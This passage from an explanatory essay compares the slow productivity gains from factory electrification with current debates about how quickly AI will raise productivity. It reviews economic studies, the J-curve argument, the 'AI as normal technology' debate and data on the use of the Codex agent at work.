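Electricity qualifies as a general purpose technology by measures of this kind. This is a reasonable answer to Moser and Nicholas, but not a fully independent one, because Petralia evaluated the measures partly by how well they picked out electricity and computing. The two studies also measure different things. Electrical ideas could have spread quickly into many fields in the 1920s and still have been cited rarely fifty years later.

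Petralia then looked for economic effects in *GPTs and Growth* (2020). He found that American counties whose inventors patented electrical technology grew faster and had higher wages than others between 1920 and 1930. These counties developed and adapted the technology, and were a smaller group than those that used it. The finding supports the idea that users' own inventions matter, though prosperous counties may also have attracted the inventors.

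### Productivity across technologies and countries

Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, compared electrification with steam and information technology, using earlier historical studies for steam and electrification. Productivity growth rose substantially about 140 years after the first steam engine, and 40 to 50 years after the original inventions in electrification and information technology. The steam lag falls to 90 years if counted from James Watt's engine, so the length of a lag depends heavily on which invention one counts from.

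Edquist and Henrekson also separated the industries that made a new technology from those that used it. They found no direct evidence that makers of steam engines or electrical machinery had the very fast productivity growth of computer makers. They suggest that measurement could explain the difference. For computers, statisticians use hedonic price indexes, which treat an improvement in quality as a fall in price, but the productivity figures for makers of steam engines and electric motors did not include this adjustment. The long lag for electricity is consistent with the claim about factory redesign but can't confirm it, because national data on timing don't show what happened inside the plants. Edquist and Henrekson also doubted that sharp tests of cause and effect were possible.

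In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014), Ristuccia and Solomou used time-series methods to test whether productivity growth rose as electricity spread. They measured electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War. The strong relationship in the United States did not generally hold in the other countries. They also examined 108 British industries, using data for 1930 and 1935 from the 1935 Census of Production, and found at most a moderate link between electricity use and labor productivity, and a weak one by many measures.

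David and Wright had concluded that British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, but Ristuccia and Solomou found that for most of the period an American worker used about three times as much electricity as a European one. In the mid-1930s the other four countries were roughly where the United States had been in 1920. Both findings can be true because motors may drive nearly all the machines in two countries while one uses far more power per worker. British manufacturers also paid about 50% more per kilowatt-hour than American ones. Britain's small acceleration may therefore partly reflect how little electricity it used, which would make it weaker evidence against electricity than it first appears.

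These results count against a general rule that electrification brings a productivity surge. They are weaker evidence about Rosenberg's separate claims, because electricity per worker does not distinguish new industries from redesigned factories. An aluminum smelter uses a lot of power per worker whatever its layout, while a well-planned workshop with unit drive may use little. The British industry data also cover only five years, during a depression.

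*Powering Up productivity* comes closest to examining factory redesign. It uses American data by county and industry from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that used more or less energy before electrification, in places nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants. If electricity raised productivity, industries near the plants that had used the most energy should have gained most. Labor productivity did rise quickly, and the gains lasted. Firms also soon increased capital per worker and reorganized, which may have contributed to the gains.

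This evidence supports the link between electricity and reorganization but conflicts with the idea that each factory had to wait decades to benefit. Where power was cheap and useful enough, manufacturers seem to have reorganized and benefited early. Much of the forty-year delay in the national figures could then reflect how long electricity took to become worthwhile for other manufacturers.

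## The electricity precedent applied to AI, 2017 to 2026

US labor productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by 1.3% from 2005 to 2016. The slowdown came as computers were becoming about as accurate as people at recognizing images and speech. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) saw this as a return of Solow's paradox. Productivity growth had also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries they checked, so a purely American cause was unlikely.

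### Four explanations for slow growth

They first considered false hopes, the possibility that AI might matter less than people expected, as nuclear power did after its promoters promised electricity too cheap to meter. They also considered mismeasurement, since free online services have benefits that national output figures miss. But several studies had found that this could not account for most of the slowdown, and the statistics had also missed benefits from earlier inventions.

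A third possibility was that a few firms captured the gains while others wasted resources fighting over them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were online ad targeting and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found some indirect support for this possibility but doubted that the waste was large enough to cancel the benefits.

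They preferred the fourth explanation, delay, because it allows the technology to be as good as it looks while productivity still grows slowly. Firms need time to install enough of a new technology to affect national figures, and more time to discover and make the complementary investments. Online sales were only 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999, when the potential of e-commerce was already widely recognized. Companies like Amazon took almost two more decades to have a large effect on older retailers.

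Brynjolfsson and colleagues also showed that productivity growth in one decade barely predicts growth in the next. In US data since 1948, the correlation between labor productivity growth in consecutive ten-year periods was 0.09. This is a good reason not to extend the slowdown into the future, but it doesn't show that a surge is likely. Their case for a surge relied on examples. If self-driving vehicles reduced the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, the private sector could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million. Output per worker would rise by 1.7%, or 0.17% a year over a decade, though this result depends entirely on the assumed number of drivers.

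Their account of the factory differs a little from Devine's and David's. They attribute the slow spread of unit drive mainly to managers who knew the old methods so well that they could not see or absorb the new ones, whereas Devine and David give more weight to old plants that were still worth running. This matters for AI because a firm can adopt an AI tool without replacing a building, but its managers may be as attached to familiar methods as the factory managers were.

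### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also distorts the productivity figures, a problem that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later described as the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm makes 100 units of output from 100 units of recorded inputs. It moves a tenth of its staff to redesigning work around AI, and output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But those employees have spent the year on work with lasting value, such as developing new procedures and training colleagues. If that work is worth the 10 units they would otherwise have made, the firm's total output is still 100 and its actual productivity has not changed.

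Later the staff return to ordinary work, and the new procedures raise output to 115. Recorded inputs are still 100, so measured productivity is 15% higher than at the start. Now the figures leave out an input, because the firm is also using the asset it built. If a year's use of that asset is worth 4 units, the true inputs are 104 and productivity has risen by about 10.6%. The measure is too low at first and too high afterwards. (The numbers are illustrative.)

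The two errors partly cancel in national figures if some firms are still redesigning while others already benefit, so a dip is visible only if many firms invest at about the same time. The idea is also hard to test early on, because a firm whose redesign fails completely also makes 90 in the first year and looks the same in the statistics as the successful one. Stock prices may help, since investors already put a value on some of these unrecorded assets, but investors can also be too optimistic.

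### The case for a slow transition

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and people adopting those products. They argue that each has its own speed limit, so faster progress in methods does not remove the limits on product development and adoption.

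In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used the electrification of factories as his analogy for the last stage, when firms have to change their organization and business models. The slides cite no source for the analogy.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from high-stakes decisions. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also point to how little people used newer tools. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images and code), but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The corresponding estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875%, a quarter of the share of work hours, as it would be if each hour of use added 25% to that hour's output.

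Such a small share of working time could explain a small national effect, even without any delay from reorganization. The IMF (2025) gives both explanations for why the gains from steam came only after 1830. Steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy, and the full benefits required moving workers into factories. The AI figures for 2024 fit the first explanation at least as well as the second.

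In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They said people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access probably speeds up diffusion slightly, since nobody has to wait for cheaper equipment or a power line, but they argue that learning and reorganizing take as long as before.

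Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan revised the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organizational change will set the pace. The largest change is in their treatment of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The 2025 essay said little about it because Narayanan and Kapoor thought better technical design could not remove obstacles outside the system. In a footnote to their September reply, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. By 2026, measuring progress toward it was first on their research agenda.

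Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the result could change quickly.

They also treat obstacles as removable. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will limit how soon patients benefit, and the next question is whether regulators and companies can make trials faster. The delay then depends partly on policy. Detroit Edison similarly shortened the delay in adopting electricity for some manufacturers by lending them motors and engineers.

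### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

When any gains from AI would begin and how long they would last are separate questions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compared generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb made work safer and easier to see, but it added to growth only until every workplace had one. An invention of this kind that raised output per hour by 5% over ten years would add about half a percentage point to annual growth in output per hour during those years, and nothing after that.

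The dynamo kept improving and led its users to further inventions, including a more flexible factory layout. Each improvement or invention brought a temporary gain, and because the gains overlapped, faster growth lasted longer. The microscope made research more efficient, so it could raise productivity growth for as long as researchers kept using it to make discoveries.

Baily and his co-authors examined how widely generative AI was spreading, whether it led to further inventions and whether it was still improving. To judge its effect on research, they looked at patents, companies' earnings calls and what people asked AI systems about. They also used case studies from finance, health care, information and electricity generation. They concluded that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

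This judgment is about the type of technology and gives little indication of timing. Baily and colleagues warn that economies have taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies. They cite experiments in which call-center workers became 14% more productive with AI, but also a McKinsey survey in which 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Both findings can be true if the gains are still confined to particular tasks, or if competition leads firms to pass them on to customers.

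Baily and his co-authors cite David's 1990 paper for the history of the dynamo. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also cite David, and neither group credits the factory story to Rosenberg. The AI debate has thus taken up David's question of why the gains from electricity came late more than Rosenberg's account of what those gains were. Baily and his co-authors come closer to Rosenberg's interests when they mention electrolysis and electric steelmaking as new processes that followed electricity.

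### Why AI might spread faster

The old-plant explanation is much weaker for office and software work, because a software company can change who writes, tests and approves its code without scrapping a building. The firm in David's comparison kept its old plant, which cost 100 a year, because building and running a new one would have cost 110. If an AI system cut the running cost to 80 a year and cost only 5 a year to set up, the firm would switch immediately.

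Adopting AI still means dealing with old programs, security rules and approval procedures. But AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, can do some of this work, whereas an electric motor could not help an engineer plan the factory around it. People already ask agents to configure applications, make sense of existing systems and write documentation.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a tool that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can just ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan. People can fit AI into their existing work with little effort because it is so general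 and in some ways resembles a human colleague.

The two sides read the evidence on doctors differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Much of the other use in that survey was for chores such as transcribing notes.

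Even the higher figure would not show that anyone had reorganized a hospital. Easy use of AI within an existing job may be closer to driving an old line shaft with an electric motor, which was also the simplest way to adopt electricity. Aggressive adopters show what is possible, but national productivity depends on what other firms do, unless the leaders grow fast enough to take their customers. Some factories had bold electrical layouts in the 1890s, but national productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

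The AI Futures Project responds that the adopters it cares most about are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects AI companies to use AI to build much more capable AI within two to ten years, and thinks those systems could help overcome the remaining obstacles. It acknowledges larger barriers in industry, where firms would have to build robots and retrofit factories, but does not think them insurmountable. If it is right, the history of electricity is a poor guide, since better dynamos never did the work of the people who designed them, though the comparison is much closer if AI remains a tool that people have to organize around.

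### How people use an AI agent at work

Johnston and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on how fast work can change. They studied Codex, an AI agent that OpenAI released in April 2025, mainly for writing software. Automated classifiers sorted users' requests without researchers reading them. The study compared people with personal accounts, people whose organizations paid for their accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. Most of its authors work at OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors.

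The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, but the groups differed greatly in how far they had moved from ChatGPT, used mostly for conversation, to Codex. The second column below shows Codex's share of the two products' output for each group, measured in tokens, the small units of text and code that AI models read and write.

| Group | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
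|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | nearly all | 99.8% |

Users were also taking on more ambitious work. The share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about half a year. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, and 26.6% used saved instructions for complex, repeated work. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output tokens rose 13-fold for the median OpenAI employee in a legal role and more than 50-fold for the median researcher.

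Johnston and his co-authors reason that if only the model's quality mattered, people would use it in much the same way wherever it was available. They take the large gaps in use as a sign that management, skills, review procedures and access to files matter too. This is plausible, but OpenAI's workers also know the technology unusually well, have no limit on how much they use it, and do more of the kind of work Codex was built for than everyone else.

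The study shows that one very favorable workplace moved almost completely to a new tool in little more than a year, which is strong evidence against assuming that every organization needs decades. But tokens measure activity, not its value, and an agent can generate a great deal of text that nobody needs. Devine's figures give similar reason for caution, since motors were common in factories before output per unit of capital began to recover.

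### Adding AI to existing work

Johnston and his co-authors review several studies of how AI changes the work itself. In a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. They saved time, especially on email, but there was little sign that the number or mix of their tasks changed. The experiment varied access to the tool but included no group whose employer had also redesigned the work, so it cannot show how much redesign would have added.

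Demirer and colleagues (2026) found that large gains on individual tasks led to smaller gains in finished output, because people still had to do the later steps. The arithmetic is simple. If a share *p* of the time needed for a product goes to tasks that AI makes *k* times as fast, total output can rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

If coding takes 40% of the time and AI makes it twice as fast, output rises by 25%. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 67%. To gain more, the firm has to speed up or remove the other steps.

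In related work, Demirer and colleagues found the largest gains where AI could carry out several consecutive steps. One likely reason is that people have to check the work each time it passes back to them. If each check takes 20 minutes, three separate AI steps need an hour of checking, while three consecutive steps may need only one check at the end. The order of the work matters for much the same reason as the placement of machines in a factory. These findings support the idea that organization affects the gains from AI, but they don't measure how long firms will take to reorganize.
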